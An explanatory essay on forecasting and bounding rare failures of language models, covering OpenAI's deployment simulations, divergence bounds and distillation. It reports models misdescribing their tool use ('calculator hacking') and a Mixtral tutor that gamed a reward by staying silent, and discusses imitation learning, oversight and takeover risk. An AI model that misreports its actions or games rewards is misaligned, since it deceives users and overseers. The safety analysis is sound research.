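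OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 behaviours such as lying about tools and encouraging emotional dependence. The forecasts of their rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

OpenAI pre-registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4, filing them publicly before checking the results (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The researchers filed the first version before the model's release in March. In April, after the release, they improved the simulation and filed the final, revised forecasts, still without having looked at the real rates.

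The simulation had a slightly worse mean score than the assumption that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been in the previous model, though it came closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours. It did better on behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer on eight of 11. For a distilled student, the equivalent assumption would be that it fails as often as its teacher.

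The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, a factor of 21. Chance can't explain the gap, because at the real rate 100,000 replies would contain about 35 cases, with a standard deviation of 6.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own deployment and compared the results with what it had done there. The model and the prompts were the same, so any difference had to come from the simulated environment. They also compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to old prompts with its simulated replies to new ones, which isolated the effect of changes in what users asked. The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest remaining error would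 have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the live product, and they have since fixed this. Tools such as web search are harder to reproduce because their results change over time.

More samples would not have removed these errors, but sample size limits how rare a behaviour the method can measure. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. It had about 200,000 conversations from each of the three earlier releases, and a behaviour that rare would appear about once in each set. The evidence for the method's accuracy covers only more common behaviours. The rarest of the 20 behaviours occurred about once in 45,000 replies in GPT-5.4's real traffic.

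Finding a new kind of failure takes more occurrences than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would detect a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. A behaviour has to appear 20 times on average to be almost certain of appearing at least ten times. In their sample of about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's deployment, that meant a rate of one in 35,000. The rule of three would have given a limit of one in 233,000 for a behaviour they already knew how to recognise.

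An outside auditor usually has no access to a developer's traffic. Williams and colleagues tested 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, up from 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data, but still small enough to distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000.

If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million would miss it about 90% of the time. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling prompts that are likely to cause the failure and then correcting for the oversampling, which is a form of importance sampling.

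## Turning a divergence bound into a sample budget

Counting failures works only for a kind of failure that someone has already identified, and developers have to repeat the count for each new kind. A divergence between teacher and student covers every behaviour at once, including those no one has identified. Developers can also get a version of it from the training loss with almost no extra work. But for a failure rate of one in 10,000, even a loss that looks excellent guarantees little about how close the student's rate is to the teacher's.

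### How a divergence limits a single behaviour

Two other measures are useful alongside the KL. The total variation between P and Q is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

The total variation between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. If the total variation between a teacher and a student is 0.02, their rates of any behaviour differ by at most two percentage points.

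The squared Hellinger distance compares square roots instead:

H²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(c) − √Q(c))²

It runs from 0 to 2. Many authors put a factor of one half in front of the sum. *On f-Divergences* (Sason, 2018) does this and also uses |P − Q| for twice the total variation, so it is worth checking the definition before using a published value in a formula.

The square roots make the Hellinger distance more sensitive to rare behaviour. Suppose a teacher never does something that its student does once in 10,000 outputs. The total variation and the squared Hellinger distance are both 0.0001. If the teacher instead does it in 50% of outputs and the student in 50.01%, the total variation is still 0.0001, but the squared Hellinger distance is only 0.00000001.

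The data-processing inequality connects these measures to a failure rate. It states that grouping outcomes together never increases a divergence, because throwing away detail can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. As Sason notes, it holds for a whole family of measures, which includes total variation, squared Hellinger distance and the KL in both directions. So take every possible output and sort it into one of two groups, "fails" and "does not fail". The teacher's probabilities become *p* and 1 − p, the student's become *q* and 1 − q, and the KL between those pairs can be no larger than the KL between the models:

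p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL(P ‖ Q)

The left-hand side is the two-outcome KL. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses the same reduction to the two-outcome case to prove inequalities about arbitrary distributions.

### What a forward KL of 0.01 nats allows

Suppose the teacher fails once in 10,000 outputs, and the forward KL between the teacher's and student's distributions over whole outputs is 0.01 nats. For 500-token answers, that averages 0.00002 nats per token, which is a very close match.

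The best-known way to turn a KL into a probability is Pinsker's inequality:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P ‖ Q) / 2)

Here it gives √0.005, or 7.1 percentage points, so the student could fail in about 7% of its outputs. That is too pessimistic. Pinsker's inequality treats a gap of one percentage point the same way near 50% as near zero, although the gap near zero produces a much larger KL. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a refined version that is much tighter for small probabilities. It also points out that the two-outcome KL itself is always at least as tight. No formula solves the two-outcome KL for *q*, but a computer can find the answer by trial. For a student that fails in 1.05% of its outputs,

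0.0001 × ln(0.0001/0.0105) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999/0.9895) = −0.0005 + 0.0105 = 0.0100

which uses up the whole 0.01 nats.

| Inequality | Highest possible student failure rate | Multiple of the teacher's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pinsker, KL of 0.01 in either direction | 7.1% | about 710 |
| Refined Pinsker, forward KL of 0.01 | 2.2% | about 215 |
| Exact two-outcome KL, forward KL of 0.01 | 1.05% | about 105 |
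| Exact two-outcome KL, reverse KL of 0.01 | 0.38% | about 38 |

The reverse KL gives a tighter upper bound because it averages over the student's outputs, so each extra failure by the student adds to the divergence, weighted by the logarithm of the ratio of the student's failure rate to the teacher's.

Neither direction of KL divergence gives a useful lower bound on the student's failure rate. A student that never fails has a reverse KL of only 0.0001 nats from this teacher. Its forward KL would be infinite, but a forward KL of 0.01 nats still permits a failure rate of about one in 10^48. So the student's rate could be anywhere from practically zero to a hundred times the teacher's.

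With a looser match, the ceiling on the student's failure rate soon becomes too high to be useful. At 0.001 nats per token, a 500-token answer has a forward KL of 0.5 nats, and by the exact calculation the student could then fail up to 39% of the time. Ruling out a student that fails more than twice as often as the teacher requires a forward KL below 0.31p, which is 0.000031 nats per output, or about 0.00000006 nats per token.

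These are worst cases. A student would reach 1.05% only if it matched the teacher perfectly in everything except this one failure. A student whose errors are thousands of slightly wrong word choices will probably come much closer to the teacher's rate. But both students have the same average loss, so a developer who looks only at the loss can't tell which one they have.

### What a training set guarantees

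A bound on the forward KL is also hard to guarantee in advance, because the KL is infinite if the student gives zero probability to any output the teacher can produce. The squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 2, and in 2024 Foster, Block and Misra proved a guarantee that uses it.

Their setting is imitation learning, in which a learner copies a demonstrator from records of what the demonstrator did. Each record is a trajectory, which for a language model is a whole output or a whole session of work. The learner has a list of N candidate policies, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each next action, and the demonstrator's own policy is on the list. The learner picks the candidate with the lowest log loss, as in sequence distillation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy then satisfies

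H² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ) / n

after *n* independent trajectories. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate the result with the halved Hellinger distance and leave out the constant. The factor of 2 belongs to the version without the half, as the proof shows:

- Take a wrong candidate Q whose squared Hellinger distance from the teacher P is *h*. Training can choose Q over P only if Q gives the sampled outputs at least as high a probability as P does.
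- For one output drawn from the teacher, the average value of √(Q/P) is at most Σ √(P·Q), which equals 1 − h/2. For *n* independent outputs the averages multiply, giving at most (1 − h/2)ⁿ, and this is no more than exp(−nh/2).
- A quantity that is never negative can reach 1 with a probability no higher than its average (Markov's inequality). The chance that Q does at least as well as P on the sample is therefore at most exp(−nh/2).
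- With N candidates, the chance that any candidate at distance *h* or more does this is at most N × exp(−nh/2). Setting that equal to δ and solving for *h* gives the bound.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of actions in a trajectory. Sriraman and colleagues explain that this was a surprise because people had long thought copying from records must go badly on long tasks. One mistake takes the learner into situations the demonstrator never visited, and the losses were thought to grow with the square of the task's length. The newer result has no such penalty, at least when the teacher is on the list of candidates.

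To get from the distance to a failure rate, apply the data-processing inequality again. It gives

(√p − √q)² ≤ H²

If H² is at most *p*, then √q lies between 0 and 2√p, and *q* lies between 0 and 4p. Foster, Block and Misra's bound reaches that level when

n = 2 ln(N/δ) / p

If ln(N/δ) is 100 and *p* is one in 10,000, this comes to 2 million trajectories. The teacher would fail about 200 times in a sample that large, and the guarantee still wouldn't exclude a student that never fails. Narrower ranges are more expensive:

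| Guaranteed range for the student's failure rate | Squared Hellinger distance needed | Trajectories, if ln(N/δ) = 100 and p = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4p | p | 2 million |
| 0.25p to 2.25p | 0.25p | 8 million |
| 0.90p to 1.10p | 0.0024p | about 840 million |

An auditor who only wanted to measure this one failure rate in the teacher to within 10% would need about a million outputs. The much larger sample sizes here give a guarantee that covers all behaviours at once, so nobody has to list them beforehand. After 2 million trajectories, a behaviour that appears in 1% of the teacher's outputs will appear in between 0.81% and 1.21% of the student's. Something the teacher never does can appear in at most about one in 10,000 of the student's outputs.

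### The fewest samples any method could use

A cleverer training method might need less data than this, but there is a limit. Imagine two teachers that are alike in every way except that one fails with probability *p* and the other with probability 2p. For small *p*, the KL from the first to the second is

p · ln(½) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − 2p)) ≈ (1 − ln 2) · p ≈ 0.31p nats per output

For independent outputs the KL adds up, so *n* outputs give 0.31pn nats. The next step is to convert this into a chance of error. Pinsker's inequality doesn't work well here, because telling the teachers apart reliably takes a large KL, and from 2 nats upwards Pinsker only limits the total variation to 1 or more, which is always true. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality stays informative:

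TV(P, Q) ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL(P ‖ Q)))

At 0.01 nats it is weaker than Pinsker's, allowing a total variation of 10% instead of 7.1%. At 3 nats it allows 97.5%, while Pinsker's gives an impossible 122%. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) also lists a simpler form due to the statistician Alexandre Tsybakov:

TV(P, Q) ≤ 1 − ½ exp(−KL(P ‖ Q))

Any test for telling the two teachers apart can mistake the safer teacher for the worse one, or the reverse. The probabilities of these two mistakes add up to at least 1 − TV, which is at least ½ exp(−0.31pn). For the total to be below 10%, exp(−0.31pn) must be below 0.2, so 0.31pn must exceed ln 5, or about 1.61. This means *n* must be at least about 5.2/p. For a failure rate *p* of one in 10,000, that is about 52,000 outputs.

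The limit applies to training as well as testing. If a method always produced a student whose failure rate was within a factor of 1.4 of its teacher's, a tester could measure the student's rate and learn which teacher it came from. The method therefore needs at least as many of the teacher's outputs as the best possible test does. This holds for any method that learns only from sampled text, though a teacher's probabilities can carry more information per output.

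Counting failures takes fairly close to the minimum number of outputs. An auditor who collects 16/p outputs expects 16 failures from the safer teacher and 32 from the other. If the auditor calls any teacher with 23 or more failures the worse one, the two error probabilities add up to 9.9%. When p is one in 10,000, this takes 160,000 outputs, about three times the theoretical minimum. The guarantee for a trained student required 2 million, and most of the difference comes from the term ln(N/δ), which accounts for choosing among N candidates.

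### Where the assumptions break down

The value of 100 for ln(N/δ) was optimistic. With δ at 5%, it corresponds to about 10^42 candidates, few enough to number with 140 bits. Nine 16-bit parameters already allow more combinations than that. An 8-billion-parameter student has 128 billion bits, and if each setting of them counts as a candidate, the requirement for a failure rate of one in 10,000 rises to about 1.8 quadrillion trajectories.

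No developer needs close to that much data to get a good student, so the count must be far too high. Huge numbers of parameter settings give nearly the same predictions, and training from a pretrained model will never reach most of the others. The effective number of candidates is surely much smaller, but nobody can measure it for a real model. It is therefore safer to use the formula to show that the data requirement grows in proportion to 1/p than to calculate how many outputs to collect.

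*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) objects to the count's assumption that the demonstrator belongs to a limited class of policies. It assumes instead that the rule for which answers are correct is simple enough to learn, and its learner aims only to give some correct answer to each question. That suits a developer who wants right answers, but it is less help to one who wants to know how often the student will fail in the teacher's particular way, because the learner has no reason to keep the teacher's mix of answers.

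The guarantee also requires that the student be able to represent the teacher exactly. Most distillation deliberately breaks this requirement by using a smaller student. Beyond some point, more samples stop helping, and training settles on whichever compromise has the lowest loss. That compromise can easily lose rare behaviours, because making a one-in-10,000 failure 100 times rarer barely raises the loss, and almost any small improvement in common word choices outweighs the increase.

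Like using a smaller student, discarding wrong answers before training can remove the teacher from the list. The sample then comes from a different distribution, and the guarantee applies to the filtered teacher. Sriraman and colleagues study a related case, where the developer samples from a noisy teacher but wants to match a clean one. In that case, learning from the noisy teacher's text can become exponentially harder as outputs get longer.

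The samples must also be independent. If the failure depends on the prompt, two million outputs from 200,000 prompts might count as only 200,000 samples, a tenth of the number required.

Finally, the prompts after release have to come from the same distribution as the prompts in training. The squared Hellinger distance between the models is an average over prompts, weighted by how common each one is, and its maximum for a single prompt is 2. With an overall distance of 0.0001, the student could therefore behave completely unlike its teacher on one in 20,000 prompts. If users start to send those prompts more often, the guarantee no longer applies.

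### How generalisation changes the requirement

The bounds must hold for the worst-case list of candidates, including lists on which a rare failure is unrelated to the teacher's other behaviour. Real failures are often related to common behaviour, and a student can then match the teacher's failure rate even if its training data contains no failures.

Suppose a teacher that tidies up files picks the wrong folder in one task out of 100 and, independently, deletes files permanently instead of moving them to the bin in one task out of 100. It then permanently deletes the wrong folder in one task out of 10,000. A sample of 3,000 outputs has a 74% chance of containing no case of this combined mistake, but it contains about 30 examples of each habit. A student that learns the two habits as independent will make the combined mistake about as often as the teacher does. The lower limit of 5.2/p doesn't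 apply here, because it assumes that the rate of the combined mistake could double with everything else unchanged, and the rates of the two common habits determine that rate.

Suppose the teacher has the same two habits but never combines them, because it always checks the folder before deleting anything permanently. Most samples of 3,000 outputs would look much the same as before, unless the text shows the check. A student that treats the habits as independent will permanently delete the wrong folder once in 10,000 tasks, which the teacher never does.

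Both students generalised in the same way, and a developer who has only the 3,000 outputs may be unable to tell which teacher produced them. Tasks in which permanent deletion is the natural choice would help, because the teacher's outputs on them would show whether it checks.

### Learners that ask when they are unsure

A different approach is to have the learner return control to the demonstrator when its data leave a rare behaviour undetermined. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed such a learner in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They wanted to guarantee that events that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely when the learner takes over. Their setting never restarts, so the learner may not get another attempt after a disaster.

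The learner starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights as it watches the demonstrator act. At each step it considers only the top models. A model qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any top model gives it. If the top models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the learner asks the demonstrator to act with the remaining probability.

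Suppose there are two top models and two actions, keeping a file and deleting it. One model puts the demonstrator's probability of deleting the file at 0.0001, and the other puts it at 0.01. The learner deletes with probability 0.0001, keeps with probability 0.99, and asks with the remaining 0.0099. If either model is correct, the learner deletes a file on its own initiative no more often than the demonstrator would. An ordinary student that averaged the two models equally would delete with probability of about 0.005.

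Cohen and colleagues tested this on a toy problem in which a travel agent chooses restaurant features for three clients. The learner had about half a million candidate models. A client would leave once the evidence was 100 to 1 that the choices came from the wrong distribution. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the learner asked for help 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

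The paper also proves, in general, that the true model stays in the top group for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where *w* is its prior weight. The expected sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help is finite, so the learner asks less often over time. As an event's probability under the demonstrator approaches zero, so does the upper limit on its probability under the learner.

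The last of these results is the one that bears on rare failures, and its numbers are discouraging. At any step, the overall chance of an action is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's, where θ is the probability of asking, because the demonstrator may take the action when asked. Those factors multiply over time, and the proof can only limit their product loosely. For an event with probability *p* under the demonstrator over *t* steps, the limit falls below 100% only if ln(1/p) is greater than roughly the cube root of

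t² · A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

where A is the number of possible actions. Take an easy case with one step, two actions, a prior weight of 10% on the true model and α at 0.001. The cube root is about 8,000, so the theorem applies only to events less likely than about one in 10^3,500. For a failure rate of one in 10,000 it gives no information. The learner may well do much better than its proof, as the toy problem suggests, and Cohen and colleagues say that they don't know whether a tighter bound is possible.

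Cohen presented the work in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, where the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a concern about how often the learner would have to query the demonstrator. Some candidate models might copy the demonstrator faithfully and then predict something harmful at one critical decision. If there are N candidates and a different one predicts something other than the correct action at each of N decisions, the learner has to query the demonstrator every time. The number of queries then grows in proportion to 1/*w*. Christiano thought *w* was probably below 2 to the power of −10^14 for a realistic model of a person, which would require an absurd number of queries.

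Cohen agreed that the number of requests could be no better than this in the worst case, and that the bound he had proved was worse, but he replied that the worst case was artificial. He argued that almost any real observation would eliminate a large share of the wrong candidates at once, so the number of requests would at first grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. That seems right for candidates that are wrong about ordinary behaviour, but the candidates that matter here are wrong only about rare behaviour. If a candidate departs from the demonstrator once in 10,000 steps, ordinary observations will take about as long to rule it out as to reveal any other failure that rare.

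Another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, sketched a rule that needs fewer requests in a comment under the same post. It assumes that the harmful candidates have a total prior weight of at most ε and that the true model has at least δ. With two possible answers, the learner makes a request only when the weights behind them differ by ε or less. The number of requests is then roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ, which stays manageable even if the true model has a tiny prior weight, as long as the harmful candidates have little weight as well. Christiano accepted this for demonstrators that always act the same way in the same situation, but still worried that ε/δ might be 2^100 or more. He also observed that training a neural network resembles finding one good candidate, whereas this method needs the competing candidates to be available at every decision.

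Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge two weaknesses. The true demonstrator has to be on the list of candidates, which is often unrealistic, and the designer has to set α well below a prior weight that nobody knows. If α is too large, the true demonstrator can drop out of the top group, and the protection is lost.

### When training continues after imitation

Developers often train an imitator further with reinforcement learning, using a penalty or limit on the reverse KL to keep the new model close to the imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that this doesn't keep the new model close to the demonstrator that the imitator copied. Imitation usually gives only a small forward KL from the demonstrator to the imitator. Because KL divergences don't obey the triangle inequality, the KL from the new model to the demonstrator can be infinite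 even when the other two divergences are small. For example, if a demonstrator never deletes files and an imitator deletes them in 0.5% of cases, the forward KL is only 0.005 nats. A new model identical to the imitator has zero KL from the imitator but infinite KL from the demonstrator.

The Hellinger distance, the square root of H², obeys the triangle inequality. If a developer distils a teacher into a student and that student into a second student, and each step keeps H² at or below *p*, the final model's failure rate is at most 9*p*.

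A limit on the KL also permits more than it seems to when the new model is trained to maximize reward. The two-outcome formula gives a reverse KL of ln(1/p) for turning an event with probability *p* into a certainty. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, that is 9.2 nats, which is small per token over a long conversation.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested this with Mixtral, an open language model, as a tutor. They rewarded it more when the pupil's replies, also written by Mixtral, sounded more positive. They limited the reverse KL from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the tutor learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the pupil counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL came from the first few silences, after which the original model also predicted silence.

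A divergence of 10 nats is enough to make certain an event that originally had a probability of about one in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 tutoring conversations in the training data had a tutor who kept answering with silence. The imitator had apparently given this simple pattern a higher probability than people ever did, and reinforcement learning found it. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat tutor's 89% of the time.

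The researchers propose limiting the KL from the cautious learner instead. As long as the true demonstrator is among its top models, that learner never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so a model within a given KL of the learner is at least as close to the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to compute a practical version. The researchers suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards one, but hesitate to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might leave out the possibility that matters.

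Two of them, Cohen and Hutter, are more optimistic about plain imitation. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) argues that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably not seize control of humanity and let it die out. No human has gained such control, so an imitator that did would be a very poor copy and easy to tell from a real person. They also reply to a version of Christiano's worry in which the harmful candidate contains intelligent beings who reproduce human behaviour until it suits them to deviate. They think a learner that favours simple explanations would select a candidate that produces the same data without the beings.

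The more often an imitator departs from human behaviour, the easier it is to tell from a person. If it does something no human would do, but only in one conversation in a million, a tester would probably have to read millions of ordinary conversations to notice.

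## Choosing what to record from the teacher

A developer who can record the teacher's probabilities may need far fewer outputs than the minimum of 5.2/p, which applies only to learning from sampled text. There are three main options:

- the text alone
- the text, with the probability that the teacher gave to each token in it
- the text, with the teacher's probability for every possible next token at each position

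*Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (Zhao and Zhu, 2023) gives examples of three levels of access to a teacher. OpenAI's interface for GPT-4 returned only text, while an older one for GPT-3 also returned the probability of each generated token. Anyone who downloads an open model such as GPT-2 can read the probability of every possible next token. Zhao and Zhu observe that more powerful models tend to come with less access. Many developers therefore work from text alone. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), for example, describes distilling reasoning from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 without their weights, logits or hidden reasoning.

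### How fast the error falls with each record

Zhao and Zhu derived the minimax rate, which is the smallest worst-case error that any learner can guarantee. They assume S possible inputs and A possible outputs, and the learner receives *n* independent pairs of an input and the teacher's output. The error is the total variation between student and teacher, averaged over inputs. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so its sample sizes are useful only for comparison.

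| Record | Minimax error | Samples for an error of 0.01, if S = 100 and A = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled outputs | √(SA/n) | 25 million |
| Sampled outputs with their probabilities | SA/n | 250,000 |
| Probabilities of all outputs | S/n | 10,000 |

A learner trained only on sampled outputs has to estimate each probability by counting, and the random error in that estimate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

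When each output comes with its probability, the learner knows that probability exactly after seeing the output once, and doesn't have to estimate it by counting. The only remaining error comes from outputs that haven't appeared yet. Doubling the number of samples halves their total probability, and so halves the error. If a teacher gives a particular bad answer to a question once in 10,000 attempts, about 30,000 attempts will probably include it at least once, which is enough to learn its probability exactly. Estimating that probability to within 10% by counting would take a million attempts.

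Recording the teacher's full probabilities for an input once gives the probability of every possible output, including outputs the teacher has never produced. The error therefore no longer depends on the number of possible outputs, and comes only from inputs missing from the sample.

These rates don't translate directly into a budget for a language model. Zhao and Zhu treat every input as a separate case, so nothing learned from one input helps with another, and their student has no pretraining. If an input is all the text before a token, S is enormous. The error from sampled outputs alone can also fall faster than the worst-case rate, as fast as 1/n, if the teacher almost always gives the same answer when a given input is repeated.

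When an output is a long text, the second record gives the probability of one exact wording, so one recorded example of a failure sets only a lower limit on the failure rate.

### Why the obvious loss is biased

A developer who has the probability of each sampled output might try to use it as a weight in the training loss:

−Σ P_T(y) · ln P_S(y), summed over the sampled outputs *y*

This formula resembles the loss for full probabilities, but it counts the teacher's probabilities twice. A likely output already appears more often in the sample, and the formula also gives each appearance more weight. As the sample grows, the student's probabilities become proportional to the squares of the teacher's. A teacher that follows three plans 70%, 20% and 10% of the time would produce a student that follows them 90.7%, 7.4% and 1.9% of the time.

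The loss distorts the probabilities of rare failures most. If a teacher has one good answer and one bad answer, and gives the bad one once in 10,000 attempts, the student will give it about once in 100 million. More data won't correct this, because the loss is lowest at these wrong probabilities. The loss is unbiased only if the teacher gives all outputs equal probability or always gives the same one.

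Zhao and Zhu fix the problem by minimising the squared difference between the logarithms of the student's and teacher's probabilities for each sampled output. That difference is zero only when the two probabilities match, however often the output appears. In a simulation with 100 inputs and 25 outputs, this method's error approached zero as the sample grew, while the naive loss's error did not.

### Rare tokens and rare sequences

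Recording the teacher's full probabilities helps most with unlikely next tokens. A single recording at a position captures even a token with a probability of one in a million, whereas it would probably take about three million samples at that position to produce that token.

They help much less with a rare failure made up of ordinary tokens. Suppose a failure happens only if the teacher makes 20 successive choices in a particular way, and each has a probability of 0.5. The failure then has a probability of 0.5²⁰, about one in a million, even though none of its tokens is rare.

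A student that gives each of these choices a probability of 0.45 matches the teacher closely at every step. Over the whole sequence, the small errors multiply:

(0.50 / 0.45)²⁰ ≈ 8.2

So the student produces the failure about eight times less often, or once in 8.6 million outputs. The forward KL at each choice is only

0.5 × ln(0.50/0.45) + 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.55) ≈ 0.005 nats

The loss over whole outputs is less than 20 times this, because half of the teacher's remaining outputs leave the path at each choice and never reach the later ones. If the student is accurate everywhere off the path, the total is about 0.01 nats per output. If it is wrong only at the last ten choices, the failure still becomes 2.9 times rarer, but the loss is only about 0.00001 nats, which gives training almost no signal to correct the error.

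The later positions are also missing from most training sets. Among 10,000 outputs, about ten would reach the eleventh choice on this path, and there is a 74% chance that none would reach the sixteenth. Recording full probabilities can't help at positions that no output reaches, though a student might still learn the later choices if they resemble the earlier ones. A developer who already has the text of the failure can also run the teacher over it once, read the probabilities at all 20 positions and multiply them.

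### Storing only part of the distribution

*Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that storing a teacher's full probabilities for a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes with the vocabulary of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. To save space, developers often keep only the K most probable tokens at each position. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) lists published studies with K between 10 and 128.

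Keeping only the teacher's top K tokens biases the student. Suppose the stored tokens account for 95% of the teacher's probability, and the most likely of them has 60%. If training treats the tokens that weren't stored as having zero probability, the loss is lowest when the student gives them nothing and gives the top token 60%/0.95 = 63.2%. The student becomes overconfident, and recording the same position again doesn't help because the same tokens are left out.

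Some developers instead rescale the teacher's and the student's probabilities so that the stored tokens add up to 1 in each. The loss then depends only on the ratios between those tokens' probabilities, so it doesn't limit the tail's total probability. Khanbayov and Kurban give an example in which the developer stores four of 12 tokens. The student's total probability for the other eight can be 60%, compared with the teacher's 20%, and the loss is still zero, even though the full forward KL is 0.335 nats.

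Distilling an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 1-billion-parameter one, using the teacher's top 256 tokens, produced a similar drift. The probability the student gave to tokens outside that list rose from about 5.0% to 7.8%, while the teacher's was 2.2%. When the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities, its figure fell slightly, to 4.7%. Adding ordinary training on the text to the top-256 method limited the rise to 5.4%, which was still further from the teacher's figure than at the start.

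A partial remedy is to group all the missing tokens into one category, which *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* calls a tail bucket. This trains the student to match the tail's total probability, but not how the teacher divides it among tokens. The bucket doesn't distinguish a harmless synonym from a token that starts a dangerous command.

### Sampling tokens at random

Anshumann and colleagues removed the bias by choosing the stored tokens at random. At each position they drew 50 tokens from the teacher's distribution, with repeats allowed, and used each token's share of the draws as its target. This gave an average of about 12 different tokens per position. A token with a probability of one in a million would appear in about one set of 50 draws out of 20,000, and its target would then be 2%. Its target therefore averages exactly one in a million, whereas a top-K list would always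 set it to zero.

The method is a simple case of importance sampling. The researchers also tried drawing tokens from flatter or sharper versions of the teacher's distribution and reweighting them, which made little difference. When every token in the vocabulary was equally likely to be drawn, the targets were so noisy that training failed.

Each stored token takes 24 bits, 17 for its identity and 7 for its count, so 12 tokens take 36 bytes. For a trillion positions that is about 36 terabytes, over 3,000 times less than the full probabilities would take.

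The researchers first trained 300-million-parameter students on 10 billion tokens, with a 3-billion-parameter teacher. They then trained 3-billion-parameter students on 100 billion tokens, with Llama-3-8B as the teacher. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Record | Loss, smaller student | Loss, larger student | Calibration error, larger student | Average task score, larger student |
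|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, without distillation | 2.81 | 2.37 | 0.3% | 55.6 |
| Top 12 tokens | 2.87 | 2.50 | 4.7% | 56.6 |
| Top 50 tokens | 2.80 | 2.40 | 1.8% | 57.1 |
| About 12 random tokens | 2.75 | 2.35 | 0.2% | 57.5 |
| Full probabilities | 2.75 | 2.34 | 0.2% | 57.5 |

Recording random tokens worked almost as well as recording full probabilities on every measure. This is because both gave nearly the same gradient, the direction in which training changes the student's parameters. The gradient from 12 random tokens was 4 degrees away from the gradient from full probabilities, compared with 58 degrees for the top 12 tokens and 30 degrees for the top 300.

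Even an unbiased sampling method can miss rare behaviour. Fifty draws give the student fifty samples of the next token, where ordinary text gives one. At any particular position, they will nearly always miss a one-in-a-million token, which a full record would include. The average over draws becomes accurate for such a token only if training includes a great many similar positions.

Developers who have the teacher's weights can store the full distribution in less space. A language model computes all its logits by multiplying a fixed matrix by its final hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers. *DeepSeek-V4* reports storing these hidden states and rebuilding the logits during training. For Qwen3-8B, Khanbayov and Kurban calculate that the hidden state takes 8,192 bytes per position, compared with 303,872 for the logits. In their test, the loss from stored hidden states was identical to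 the loss from a running teacher at each of 200 training steps.

### The dispute over the token tail

Researchers disagree about how much a student loses when it never sees the tail of the teacher's probabilities. In November 2026, Ghita and Desai of NVIDIA reported in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* that reasoning scores stayed stable without the tail. They distilled Qwen3-4B into a 1.7-billion-parameter student using 536,258 reasoning examples. They compared the teacher's full probabilities with truncated lists of different lengths, rescaled to add up to 1, and trained three students with each.

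On the 12,032-question MMLU-Pro test, the students trained on full probabilities scored 47.4% on average, compared with 47.7% for those trained on the top 15 of 151,936 tokens. The result was similar for a 4-billion-parameter student of Qwen3-8B. The stored lists took 116 gigabytes for about 906 million positions. Full logits at 16 bits each would have taken about 275 terabytes.

*Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) also reports little sign of harm. A student trained on a stored list of the teacher's top 100 tokens had almost the same training loss as one trained with the teacher running alongside it. Storing the list cut peak memory from 103 to 78 gigabytes and the time per step from 25.9 to 18.5 seconds. But a similar training loss is weak evidence about the tail, because unlikely tokens contribute little to the loss.

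Other studies, including the one by Anshumann and colleagues, did find a drawback. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that keeping only the top 128 tokens raised the loss on new text by 0.11 nats.

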